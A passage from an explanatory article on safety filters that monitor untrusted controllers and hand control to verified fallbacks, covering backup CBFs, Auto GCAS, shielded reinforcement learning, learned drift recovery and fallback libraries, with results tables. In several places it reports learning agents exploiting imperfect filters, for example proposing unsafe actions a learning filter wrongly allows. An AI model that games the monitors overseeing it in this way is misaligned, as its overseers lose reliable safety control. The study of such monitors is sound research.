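| Hallway: untrusted command unchanged | 28.8% of steps | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: goal reached | No | No | Yes |
| Motorway: untrusted command unchanged | 60.8% of steps | 67.5% | 100% |
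| Motorway: goal reached | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fallback was the same for all three filters, so these differences come entirely from the monitor's rule. In the hallway, the override rate fell from about 71% with the backup CBF to 12.5% with gatekeeper. These rates are not quite comparable, because a backup CBF may change a command only slightly while gatekeeper replaces it outright. On the motorway, the car could safely have stayed in its lane throughout, so the interventions by MPS and the backup CBF were all unnecessary.

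Each figure is an average over only five runs, in situations that expose the weakness of judging safety by the backup manoeuvre. The figures show that the monitor's rule can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters in ordinary driving. They also count control steps rather than the reward a learning agent loses.

In the hallway, gatekeeper took about 11 milliseconds per update because it searched many switching times, while MPS took 1.3 milliseconds. Kim and colleagues reduced gatekeeper's time to 1.3 milliseconds by checking all the switching times in parallel. They note that a poor backup policy can hide the benefit of a better rule, because a poor policy shrinks the recoverable set that all three filters rely on.

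### Enlarging the permitted region

A fallback may be able to rescue the system from more states than the filter can verify. Suppose the filter in the braking example checks only three seconds ahead and requires the car to have stopped by then. The gentle fallback can reduce the car's speed by only 12 m/s in that time, so the filter would never let the car go faster than that, even with a kilometre of empty road. Checking five seconds ahead would raise the limit to 20 m/s with the same brakes.

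A larger terminal set could achieve the same thing. If engineers had already proved that the fallback can stop the car from 8 m/s with at least 8 metres of free road, the filter's prediction could end once the car reached that state. Three seconds of braking from 20 m/s slows the car to 8 m/s, so the three-second horizon would be enough. According to Hobbs and colleagues, longer predictions need more computing during operation and are more vulnerable to noise and errors in the model, but large terminal sets may be too difficult to work out in advance for a complicated machine.

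Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, measured the effect of the horizon by simulating a quadrotor drone. The untrusted controller tried to lower the drone into a slot one metre wide, whose top was 10 metres above the goal. The fallback returned it to a hover 2 metres above the slot. With a five-second horizon, a standard backup CBF stopped the drone 8.64 metres above the goal. With 7.5 seconds, the drone got down to 5.04 metres, and with ten seconds it reached the goal. Doubling the horizon roughly doubled the computing time for each prediction, from 1.2 to 2.5 milliseconds.

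Their own method keeps the five-second horizon but reuses earlier backup paths. When the filter finds a path that leads back to the hover, it stores a chain of small regions along it, after checking that the backup policy will carry the drone from each region to the next. A later predicted path then only has to reach one of the stored regions, because the rest of the way back is already known to be safe.

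The filter added to its stored regions three times during the flight. The lowest height at which the drone could safely come to rest fell from 8.64 metres to 5.33, then 2.36, and finally to half a metre below the goal. The drone reached the goal, and from 15 seconds onwards the untrusted controller flew it without correction. By the end the filter had stored 6,229 regions, which added at most half a millisecond to each step. The untrusted controller gained freedom because the filter could prove more about what the backup controller, which never changed, was already able to do.

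*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to enlarge the terminal set before the system starts running. The method starts with a small terminal set and uses polynomial-based optimisation to find a larger region from which a controller can provably reach the small set. If certain further conditions hold, the larger region can itself serve as the terminal set.

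The tests used a simple model of a vehicle and the sideways motion of a quadrotor. The recoverable set became noticeably larger in both cases, but the untrusted controller stayed in charge for only slightly longer in the quadrotor test, compared with a bigger gain in the vehicle test. A larger recoverable set helps only if the untrusted controller would steer the system into the added part.

Using one backup controller both to return the system to the terminal set and to hold it there also restricts where the untrusted controller may go. The backup controller must often make gentle corrections to hold the system in the set without exceeding what the motors can deliver, and this can make it slow to return from further away. In *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a separate controller for the return and switch to the verified one when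 the system reaches the terminal set.

The return controller needs no proof that it can hold the system in the terminal set, because the filter relies on it only where the prediction shows that the system will arrive there safely. At worst, a badly chosen return controller shrinks the permitted region to the terminal set, but the safety guarantee still holds. In a simulated quadrotor landing, a standard backup CBF kept the drone close to its hover. A separate return controller let the drone get much closer to the goal, but only a version that adjusted the controller's settings during the flight reached it. All three kept the drone safe. Learned recovery controllers extend this idea of a more capable but less thoroughly verified fallback.

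The permitted region may also have to shrink when the sensors can't see everything. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) considers robots moving among obstacles that may hide other obstacles. Its filter assumes that a hidden obstacle could be anywhere in a blind area and could move in any direction up to a known top speed. The space the obstacle might occupy therefore grows as the filter predicts further ahead, and the backup path has to avoid all of it.

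In a test with two wheeled robots at a blind crossing, a filter that accounted for only visible obstacles reacted too late and the robots collided. The new filter steered its robot away from the blind area before the other robot came into view, and its robot reached the goal.

In the most crowded simulations, *OcclusionCBF* completed 86 of 100 trials with a robot that steers like a wheeled vehicle and 70 of 100 with one that can accelerate in any direction but needs room to brake. These were the best results among the filters and planners that treated every safety condition as strict. Relaxing the terminal condition raised the second robot's success rate in the denser trials, but removed *OcclusionCBF*'s mathematical guarantee. The guarantee also requires the robot to be in the recoverable set after every new observation, and a sudden change in what the robot can see may put it outside that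 set.

### A deployed example: Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the system that recovered the F-16 over Arizona, relies on a single fixed manoeuvre, which is to roll the aircraft level and pull up. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Lockheed Martin designed it to use GPS and a digital map of the terrain. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre. It starts the manoeuvre when that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, and ends it as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the terrain.

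The harder the system can pull up, the later it can take over. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s and pulling 5g, of which 1g only offsets gravity, follows a curve with a radius of roughly 1,000 metres. It would lose about 500 metres of height while pulling out of a 60-degree dive. At 3g it would lose about 1,000 metres, so the system would have to take over much higher. These estimates leave out the time needed to roll level.

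The designers wanted the system to intervene late because they ranked avoiding interference above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements in order of priority as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. This order and the ability to switch the system off helped pilots accept it.

Researchers ran a study in 1995 to find out what pilots would regard as interference. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they felt uncomfortable waiting any longer. The designers measured timing as the number of seconds left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS takes over with less time than that remaining, it does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

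As with the car at the bridge, a system that relies on a fixed pull-up can still intervene unnecessarily when the pilot has a different plan. Someone flying low through a valley might intend to turn away from a hillside that the aircraft could no longer climb over. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose a setting with smaller buffers for low-level flying, which reduces unwanted interventions but gives less protection.

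Less agile aircraft, such as small drones and cargo planes, can't rely on such a strong pull-up, so experimental versions for them consider three or more manoeuvres. A common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and start it just before it is too late. The aircraft can then fly anywhere that at least one manoeuvre could rescue it, so adding a manoeuvre can enlarge the permitted region even if the existing ones don't improve.

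Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure before testing ended in 2010. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s carried the system, and it had saved four pilots. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, though the current total may be higher.

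According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported in December 2026 that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install it on Israeli F-16s.

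These results are good evidence that a simple fallback can protect a capable but fallible pilot without taking away much freedom, but they come from a setting that suits the fallback. A fighter can recover from most of the positions it normally flies in, and the pilot wants to avoid the ground. An untrusted controller that constantly pushed against the limit would trigger far more interventions. We also can't infer the false alarm rate from the number of lives saved. Measuring it would require counting the times the system pulled up when the pilot was in no danger.

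## How much reward does a learning agent lose behind a safety filter?

An agent that is still learning can adapt to the filter that overrides it. If having an action blocked leads to a poor result, the agent can learn to propose a better one that the filter will allow. In the long run, it therefore loses reward mainly when the filter blocks safe actions that the best policy would have used. The number of those actions depends on how well the fallback can keep the system safe, and the fallback's skill at the task itself may not matter at all.

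A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, so it has to try some bad actions to learn that they are bad. This is a problem if the agent is a robot that can break. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) proposes putting a shield around the agent while it learns.

Engineers build a classical shield from a formal statement of the safety rules and a simplified model of the environment, as *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) explains. The model usually rests on worst-case assumptions, so the method suits familiar environments or simple rules. At each step the shield removes the unsafe actions, and the agent picks any of the rest. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) points out that shielding interferes less with the agent than the Simplex architecture, which replaces an unsafe action with a particular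 safe one.

Researchers usually measure an agent's return, which is its total reward with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. If the agent can earn at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

### A limit on the loss

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a training method called SAILR. Its filter compares the risk of failure if the agent takes its proposed action before the backup policy takes over with the risk if the backup takes over at once. If the proposed action adds more than a set margin of risk, the backup takes over. The learning algorithm treats this as the end of the run, with a penalty of 1. After training, the learned policy runs without the filter.

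The method comes with a limit on how much return the learned policy can lose against any other policy, called the comparator:

lost return ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

P is the chance that the filter would override the comparator at some point in a run. The comparator could be the best policy that meets the safety requirement. The learning error, ε, is how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one in the training problem. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of an override, the agent loses at most 2 on the scale of 100, plus the learning error.

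The proof compares the comparator's return in the real world with its return in the training problem, where an override ends the run. The two returns are identical until the first override, when the comparator can lose at most 100 in future reward and 1 for the penalty. A 1% chance of an override therefore lowers its expected return by at most 1.01, which the published formula rounds up to 2. In the training problem, the learned policy's return is at most ε below the comparator's. The learned policy's return in the real world is no lower than in training, because the real world has no penalty and rewards are never negative.

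P is the chance that the filter overrides the comparator at least once in a run, not the share of steps it overrides. With γ = 0.99, every step of that run has a 1% chance of being the last. If the filter would override the comparator at random on one step in 10,000, P would be about 1%. At one step in 100, P would be about 50% and the limit would be almost 100, so the agent could lose nearly all its reward without exceeding it.

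The backup has to be safe, with high probability, from the point where each run starts, but it doesn't have to earn any reward. In one of Wagener and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot earned reward for moving quickly along a circular path, part of which was out of bounds. The backup braked until the robot stopped. All three versions of SAILR in this test beat the standard methods on return, safety after training and the number of violations during training.

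In a second test, on a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, SAILR's return was similar to that of constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method that limits the expected amount of rule-breaking. SAILR had far fewer violations during training.

### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

SAILR's formula allows for some loss whenever the filter might override the comparator. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), proves that an agent behind a suitable filter loses no reward in the long run. The proof requires that failure never happens, whereas Wagener and colleagues allow a small chance of it.

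Their definition of safety starts from the viability kernel, the largest safe set that any fallback could hold. An action is safe if all its possible results stay inside that set. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

- Whatever the agent proposes, the system carries out a safe action.
- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every run starts inside the viability kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, rewards and filter don't change over time. Under these assumptions, the agent stays safe throughout training, however badly it chooses. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter if its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the highest available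 behind the filter, it is also within ε of the return of the best policy that never fails, as long as the filter stays in place after training.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Suppose a robot has five possible actions in some situation, three of them safe. Whatever the agent proposes, the robot carries out one of those three, and the agent can choose which one by proposing it. So the best result the agent can get through the filter is the best result that any safe action gives.

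This is true in every situation, so the highest achievable return satisfies the same equations in the filtered problem as in the problem of finding the best policy that never fails. Because later rewards count for less, these equations have only one solution, so the two returns are equal.

The proof doesn't depend on which safe action the filter substitutes. A poor substitute may reduce reward during training, but the agent can eventually learn to propose the best safe action itself. By contrast, when a weaker language model answers a blocked request, the quality of its answer matters every time.

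### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, a small car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle while staying inside a wall. They ran each method five times from different random starting points.

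They used reinforcement learning to train a fallback that tries to avoid failure, together with an estimate of how safe each situation is. They built two filters from these. The value filter uses only the estimate. The rollout filter simulates the agent's action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without failing.

The baselines for the filters were CPO and an unfiltered agent that used the same learning algorithm as the filtered agents. The unfiltered agent's runs ended at the first violation, which gave it an incentive to learn to avoid violations.

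| | Goal: violations in training | Goal: final return | Circle: violations in training | Circle: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | None | About the same as unfiltered | None | Highest |
| Value filter | Some | About the same as unfiltered | Some | About the same as unfiltered |
| Unfiltered agent | Second most | – | Most | – |
| CPO | Most | Equal to the others, but only after longer training | Second most | About the same as unfiltered, but only after longer training |

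The agent with the rollout filter also learned faster on the Circle task. Driving faster there makes the agent more likely to hit the wall, and Oh and colleagues suggest the filter let it spend more of its training on useful driving.

These results show that the filters did not keep the agent from learning to do as well as an unfiltered agent. They don't show whether it reached the best possible safe return, because that return is unknown for these tasks. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout filter allowed only actions after which its own fallback could stop the car, but that rule may block few actions for a small car that stops easily.

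The fallback also needed 2 million simulated steps of training, compared with 100,000 for the Goal task and 150,000 for the Circle task. The violation counts cover only the training on the tasks, not the fallback's training.

### Why the two results agree

The two theorems agree where they overlap. Wagener and colleagues note that P is zero if the comparator never fails and the filter uses the safest possible backup, estimates that backup's risk exactly, and adds no margin. The only loss that SAILR's formula then allows is the learning error, which matches Oh and colleagues' result.

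An agent behind a perfect filter loses no reward because the filter permits the largest safe set that any fallback could keep the system inside. A real fallback may be able to keep it only inside a smaller set. The proof still works for that set, as long as the filter allows every action that keeps the system inside it and replaces every other action with one that does. The agent then learns the best policy available within the smaller set. Its loss is the difference in reward between that policy and the best one in the largest set, so the fallback's competence limits the agent's performance.

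The loss can be large. For the car in fog, the gentle fallback limited the speed to 20 m/s, while the strong one allowed about 28 m/s. An agent rewarded for speed would learn to drive at 20 m/s behind the gentle fallback, and further training would not make it faster.

SAILR's formula is of little use here. The filter would almost certainly override a policy that drove at 28 m/s, so P would be close to 1 and the limit would exceed the highest possible return.

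Requiring that failure never happen can also rule out almost every action. If a strong enough gust is always possible, however unlikely, a drone may have no action that guarantees its safety. The viability kernel would then be empty and the theorem would not apply.

### Allowing a small risk

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, allows a small risk of failure. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid failure. A backup's safe set contains the situations from which the backup's chance of ever failing is below a limit. The largest possible safe set comes from using the safest policy available in each situation. It contains every backup's safe set, because the safest policy is no more likely to fail than the backup from any starting point.

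A better backup therefore has a safe set closer to the largest one, which gives the task policy more freedom. The safety guarantee only requires a backup that is good enough from the starting situations. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, under certain conditions, training makes the backup's safe set converge to the largest one and the task policy converge to the best policy that the filter's risk limits allow.

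The experiments tested three versions of the method. The exact version starts with an accurate model of the environment, so it can calculate the safest backup before training starts. The model-based version estimates how the environment works from experience, and the model-free version learns the risks directly.

The table below covers two tests in which at least 99% of runs had to be safe. In Colour Bomb, the agent collects rewards on a grid. If it steps on a certain kind of square, it must reach another kind within ten steps and stay there for two. In Mini Pacman, it has to collect one piece of food and avoid a ghost.

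| | Colour Bomb: return | Colour Bomb: safe runs | Mini Pacman: return | Mini Pacman: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 32.7 | 0% | 0.989 | 39.6% |
| RECREG, exact | 26.3 | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| RECREG, model-free | 26.5 | 97.9% | 0.912 | 89.4% |
| RECREG, model-based | 23.2 | 99.6% | 0.063 | 98.4% |

At most part of the drop from 32.7 to 26.3 in Colour Bomb counts as lost value in the sense used for the navigation app, because the unfiltered agent earned its extra reward while breaking the rule in every run. In Mini Pacman, the exact version earned slightly more than the unfiltered agent and was almost always safe. A filter with a good enough backup therefore reduced reward little or not at all in that game.

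The model-based version earned almost nothing in the same game and still narrowly missed the safety target. Mini Pacman has 8,124 possible states, far more than the other tests have, and Goodall and Belardinelli say that estimation and exploration are harder in large environments. The exact version showed that a safe backup existed, but a filter that has to learn the backup and its risks may not be able to use it.

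RECREG lost more reward in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. There, the agent saw only camera images and had to learn to predict what would happen next, and the filter relied on those predictions too.

| | Return without a filter | Return with RECREG | Drop in return | Violation rate without a filter | Violation rate with RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 | 17.3 | 22% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
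| PointGoal2 | 20.6 | 7.9 | 62% | 18.8% | 2.1% |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 57% | 8.4% | 0.4% |

Some of this drop was probably unavoidable, because the unfiltered agent could take shortcuts through hazards. A method that penalised violations without overriding any actions kept more of the return in all three tasks but had more violations than RECREG. Oh and colleagues' car had distance sensors and a fixed layout, so the difference in results may come from how much information each filter had about its surroundings.

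An agent can follow a safety rule that fits the task without losing reward, even when the filter has to learn. In the Atari game Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen and surface only with a rescued diver on board. The agent's average score was 3,140 with the RECREG filter and 2,440 without a filter, and it violated the rule slightly less often with RECREG.

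### How strict to make the filter

Könighofer and colleagues' shield looks a set number of steps ahead and blocks an action only if its risk exceeds the lowest available risk by more than a threshold. At least one action is therefore always allowed, even if every action is dangerous. If the shield doesn't look far enough ahead, the agent may reach a position where all its options are bad.

SAILR's filter compares the risk of the agent's action with the backup's. If the backup is certain to fail from some situation, no action can be worse, so the filter lets the agent try to avoid failure itself. A filter with a fixed limit on risk would keep handing control to the backup, even though the backup couldn't help.

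A small margin at each step can add up over a run. In SAILR's guarantee, a margin of η can raise the chance of failure by up to η/(1 − γ), which is 100η when γ is 0.99. A margin of 0.0001 could add one percentage point. Wagener and colleagues used margins of 0.08 and 0.2 in some of their tests, where the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. They made the filters stricter by counting situations close to failure as partly unsafe. The theorem therefore does not explain the low number of violations, which is experimental evidence that the filters worked.

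RECREG has to share a total risk limit among all the steps of a run. In a test with 400 steps and a 5% limit, equal shares would allow a risk of only 0.0125% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli found that equal shares are typically too cautious. Instead, they subtract from the limit only the risk of failing at the current step and carry the rest forward.

ProbShield divides the risk among the possible next situations, which in theory preserves the best policy under the overall limit but gives the agent a much more complicated set of choices. In Colour Bomb, ProbShield's return was 19.0, compared with 26.3 for the exact version of RECREG. The two methods used different learning algorithms, which may account for some of the gap.

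Oh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for their value filter and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations, which were 0.4 for the Goal task and 0.1 for the Circle task. The published returns therefore come from tuned thresholds, and a badly chosen threshold might reduce the return much more.

### When an agent keeps proposing blocked actions

A filter can step in constantly without reducing the return. An agent that earns reward for speed might hold the accelerator down and let the filter set the speed. If the filter always substituted the best safe action, this policy would earn as much as any safe policy could, with a very high override rate. So we can't infer the override rate from the return. Neither Wagener and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues report how often their filters stepped in.

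Real filters often substitute a worse action. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept attempting unsafe actions. The repeated overrides made the system swing back and forth, a problem known as chattering. Training with the filter in place should help, because the agent experiences the result of each override.

Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this is not enough when the filter is also learning. Early on, the filter may wrongly allow an unsafe action that earns a high reward, and the agent may get stuck proposing it. This problem is consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem, since a perfect filter never lets an unsafe action through. Goodall and Belardinelli's method teaches the task policy that a blocked action is worth zero, the lowest possible value because rewards in their setting are never negative.

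### Removing the filter after training

An agent trained with a safety filter may be dangerous without one. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents, with and without a filter, to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The agents with a filter did better during training in every case, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without one.

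An agent whose shield blocks every unsafe action never observes the harm those actions would do, so it may rate them as highly as any others. Könighofer and colleagues tried giving the agent a negative reward for each blocked action, but this didn't solve the problem. They concluded that the agent still needs the shield after training.

Wagener and colleagues designed SAILR so that engineers could remove the filter, but the safety of the final policy then depends on how well it has learned. If the policy falls short of the best return by ε, its chance of failure may exceed that of the shielded system by up to ε divided by the penalty for an override. With a shortfall of 1 on the scale of 100 and a penalty of 1, that limit would be an extra 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

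A penalty of 100 would reduce this to one percentage point. With a 1% chance of an override, it would also raise the possible loss of return from 1.01 to 2. In tests on the half-cheetah, larger penalties lowered the return and made the final policy safer.

SAILR also requires that the agent always has at least one action that the filter would allow. Suppose a path earns a reward of 1 but leads to a situation where the filter blocks every action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 on the next step counts as only 0.99. The agent gains 0.01 overall, so it learns to take the path, which ends in failure without the filter.

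This is probably what happened with one of the filters for the half-cheetah, which checked only one step ahead. It prevented every violation during training, but the final policy was consistently unsafe without it. Another filter used a backup that planned 16 steps ahead, and the policies trained with it stayed safe after the filter was removed. Each of those training runs took 24 hours on a 64-core server. A backup too slow for everyday use can still help during training if it plans far enough ahead.

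## Can the fallback be made more capable and still be trusted?

A more capable fallback gives the untrusted system more freedom only if the monitor can predict what the fallback will manage. Simple controllers are the easiest to predict. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a shield is often easier to prove safe if the backup comes from a restricted class, such as linear controllers, whose corrections are proportional to the error.

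The team that built the delivery robot's Simplex system kept its fallback simple to make it easier to verify. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that verification software has to follow whole ranges of possible positions through the controller's equations, and its estimates can become looser with every step. They therefore chose a geometric steering rule. They also changed the standard version, in which the robot's speed and how far ahead it aims depend on each other, because that loop would have made the estimates even looser. Verifying one setting of the rule still took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

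Simple fallbacks can recover from fewer situations. Electronic stability control, a standard safety system in cars, is good at preventing skids by braking individual wheels, but it can do little once the car is skidding. A fallback may also lack power rather than skill. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned controllers in mobile phone networks, requires a fallback that can act more strongly than the policy it replaces, because otherwise it could not undo what that policy did.

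### A fallback that learned to drift

Expert drivers can recover from a skid by drifting, which means deliberately letting the tyres slide and controlling the car with both throttle and steering. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, tested whether a learned controller could do the same. They first trained it to race in simulation using reinforcement learning, rewarding progress around the track and penalising it for going off the track. The controller learned, without being told to drift, that drifting was the fastest way through the corners.

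They then trained the same controller to recover. Each run began in a straight lane with the car already out of control. The controller earned 100 points for regaining control, lost 50 for leaving the lane, and lost 1 for each second it took. To count as recovered, the car had to point within about 5 degrees of the lane's direction and turn at no more than 10 degrees per second, among other conditions.

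The test used 294 starting states, combining seven angles of slide, seven rates of spin, two speeds and three headings. In the most extreme states, the car was sliding almost sideways and spinning about twice a second. Training had covered slides of up to 20 degrees and spins of up to 45 degrees per second. Ilie and colleagues widened the test range until no controller could recover from its corners, so the comparison between controllers is more informative than any one success rate.

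The study compared the learned controller with two conventional ones. The Stanley controller is a standard path tracker that steers according to the car's heading and its distance from the path. The model predictive controller plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step.

| Controller | Recovered, of 294 | Of the 38 states Stanley recovered | Of the other 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley path tracker | 38 | 38 | 0 |
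| Model predictive controller | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| Learned: racing, then recovery | 109 | 37 | 72 |
| Learned: racing only | 95 | 36 | 59 |
| Learned: recovery only | 94 | 36 | 58 |
| Learned: recovery only, wider range of skids | 87 | 36 | 51 |
| Learned: recovery only, range widened in stages | 92 | 36 | 56 |

The last four rows show where the improvement came from. A controller trained only on racing did as well as one trained only on recovery, and one trained on both did better than either. Practising recovery from more extreme skids did not give the same benefit as racing. On the 38 states that Stanley could handle, the combined controller was also more than twice as fast, averaging 0.35 seconds instead of 0.79.

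The conventional controllers had some handicaps. Stanley could only steer, so it held the car's starting speed. The model predictive controller used a simplified model of the tyres, because a full one would have been too slow to run. Ilie and colleagues do not claim to have beaten the best predictive controllers that can drift.

They then retrained the learned controller for a real one-tenth-scale car with plastic tyre covers, driven on a smooth floor. They replayed recorded commands to put the car into three kinds of skid, and tested the learned controller and Stanley 30 times each on every kind. One run's data was corrupted, which left 179 runs.

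| Skid | Learned controller | Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 of 30 recovered | 21 of 30 |
| Medium | 28 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| Hard | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

So the advantage carried over to a physical car, at least on a straight path with a motion-capture system tracking the car's position.

The learned controller has no formal guarantee, and the experiment measured only how often the controller could rescue a car that was already out of control. It included no untrusted driver or monitor, so it did not measure how much more freedom such a driver could have. To allow more freedom, a monitor would have to predict which skids the controller could handle. Success at 109 points does not show what would happen between them, and a monitor that let a driver enter the hard skid would be relying on a rescue that failed half the time.

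An operator could still use this learned controller without relying on it. The monitor could keep the untrusted driver within the region that a verified controller can handle, and call the learned one only if the car left that region anyway, perhaps because of ice. This would make the car safer but would not give the driver any more freedom.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

The learned controller failed in one state from which Stanley recovered. A system that always picked the right controller would have rescued the car from 110 states. A system can also choose among several verified fallbacks, none of which has to become more complicated. The untrusted controller may then enter any state from which at least one fallback could rescue it, as with the experimental collision-avoidance systems that choose among several manoeuvres.

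Jäger and colleagues tried 24 settings of the delivery robot's steering rule and kept two. The robot can recover from more situations with the slow setting, which has a target speed of 1 metre per second, but it recovers sooner with the fast one, which has a target speed of 1.5 metres per second.

The situations each setting can recover from also depend on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues verified each range of bends separately. As the robot drives, its decision module combines only the results for the bends just ahead. This gives a larger region than a single certificate for all paths, which could include only the situations that are recoverable on every possible bend.

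Each arrangement was tested in 1,000 simulated runs, with the untrusted controller's steering reversed for three seconds in every run. The fallback took over at an average of 0.406 metres from the path with the slow setting alone, 0.392 metres with the fast setting alone, and 0.439 metres with both. The robot never went beyond its one-metre limit. Using both settings gave the untrusted controller about 12% more room than using the fast setting alone, which was the only single setting that ran at the same target speed as the pair.

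These simulations used the same equations as the proof, so predicting one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead was enough. The real robot did not follow the equations exactly, and with a one-step prediction it strayed as far as 11 metres from the path. With ten steps, each setting was safe by itself, but the two together broke the limit three times. With 15 steps, every arrangement was safe and the robot stayed within 0.7 metres of the path. A longer prediction makes the fallback take over sooner, so allowing for errors in the model removed some of the freedom that the second setting had added.

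On an outdoor track, the team used a neural network that had learned to drive by copying a person. It needed only three interventions in three runs, none much longer than a second. This shows that the arrangement seldom interferes with a good driver, but the runs were a weak test of how well the arrangement would contain a bad one.

Adding fallbacks can help much more when the usual one is wrong for the situation. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a narrow hospital corridor with stretchers coming towards it. The stretchers filled the corridor and moved slightly faster than the robot could, so they would reach it whether it stopped or retreated. The robot's library of fallbacks included stopping, reversing, steering in 12 directions and entering a nearby room. The filter simulated each for 7.2 seconds and chose among those that stayed safe.

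The robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 cases. The best filter with a single fallback, which retraced the robot's route, succeeded in 14. However, a large library can be almost useless if the monitor chooses badly from it. The successful version picked the fallback that left the widest choice of commands. Another version with the same library picked the fallback that required the smallest change to the current command, which often left the robot with few options later. It succeeded only once.

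A theorem in the same paper gives a condition for a library to be large enough. Suppose some manoeuvre would clear every obstacle by at least half a metre. If the library contains a manoeuvre that always stays less than half a metre from that path, that manoeuvre will also avoid them. Tighter spaces therefore need a larger library.

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues gained far more than Jäger and colleagues did, but they gave up more of the safety guarantee. Their fallbacks have to be safe for only the next 7.2 seconds, given the obstacles the robot has detected so far. In 12 of the 100 cases, the robot collided or the filter found no valid command. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues prove lasting safety only for libraries of fully certified backups under conditions that don't change.

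### Adding skills to a tested fallback

Some fallbacks are trusted because they have passed tests, not because they have been proven safe, and those test results may no longer apply after any improvement. Retraining a neural network changes its behaviour slightly on all inputs, so engineers have to repeat all the tests. They also have to do this when an operator replaces a fallback language model with a newer one.

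*Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) measures what is given up to avoid this. In its experiments, simulated humanoid robots follow recorded movements, such as a dance, while something pushes them. The original controller never changes. When a push makes the robot fail, the method searches for a correction that would have prevented the failure and learns an entry rule for when to apply it. The rule must not apply the correction in any state from a protected set of earlier successful runs. The correction and its rule are added to the controller only if the robot can then recover without help and repeats every protected run exactly.

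If the new rule stays off in every state of an old run, the run repeats exactly. In the first state, the controller issues the same command as before. The simulator has no randomness, so the robot reaches the same second state, and so on to the end.

Li and colleagues added two skills to each of four controllers, one for each of two movements on each of two robots. They then tested each controller on 48 new pushes. The original controllers survived 60 of these 192 pushes, and the improved ones survived 122, including every push the originals had survived.

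To measure how many recoveries the guarantee prevented, the researchers learned the entry rules again without protecting the old runs. The controllers then survived 144 pushes, gaining 33 recoveries and losing 11. The guarantee had therefore prevented a net 22 of a possible 84 extra recoveries, or about a quarter. But without it, 46 of the 83 previously protected runs also changed, and eight of those now ended in failure.

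The loss caused by the guarantee varied a good deal between movements. For one movement, the guarantee prevented 13 recoveries and avoided no failures on the new pushes. For another, it prevented nine recoveries and avoided six failures. Li and colleagues also tried protecting only the runs that would otherwise have changed, but this did not reduce the loss, because those were the runs in which the new rule would have acted and therefore the ones that restricted it.

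An engineer responsible for a fallback might accept this tradeoff, because the old test results remain valid. But the guarantee covers only recorded runs in a simulator, not new situations or a physical robot, where no two runs are identical.

### Checking the plan instead of the controller

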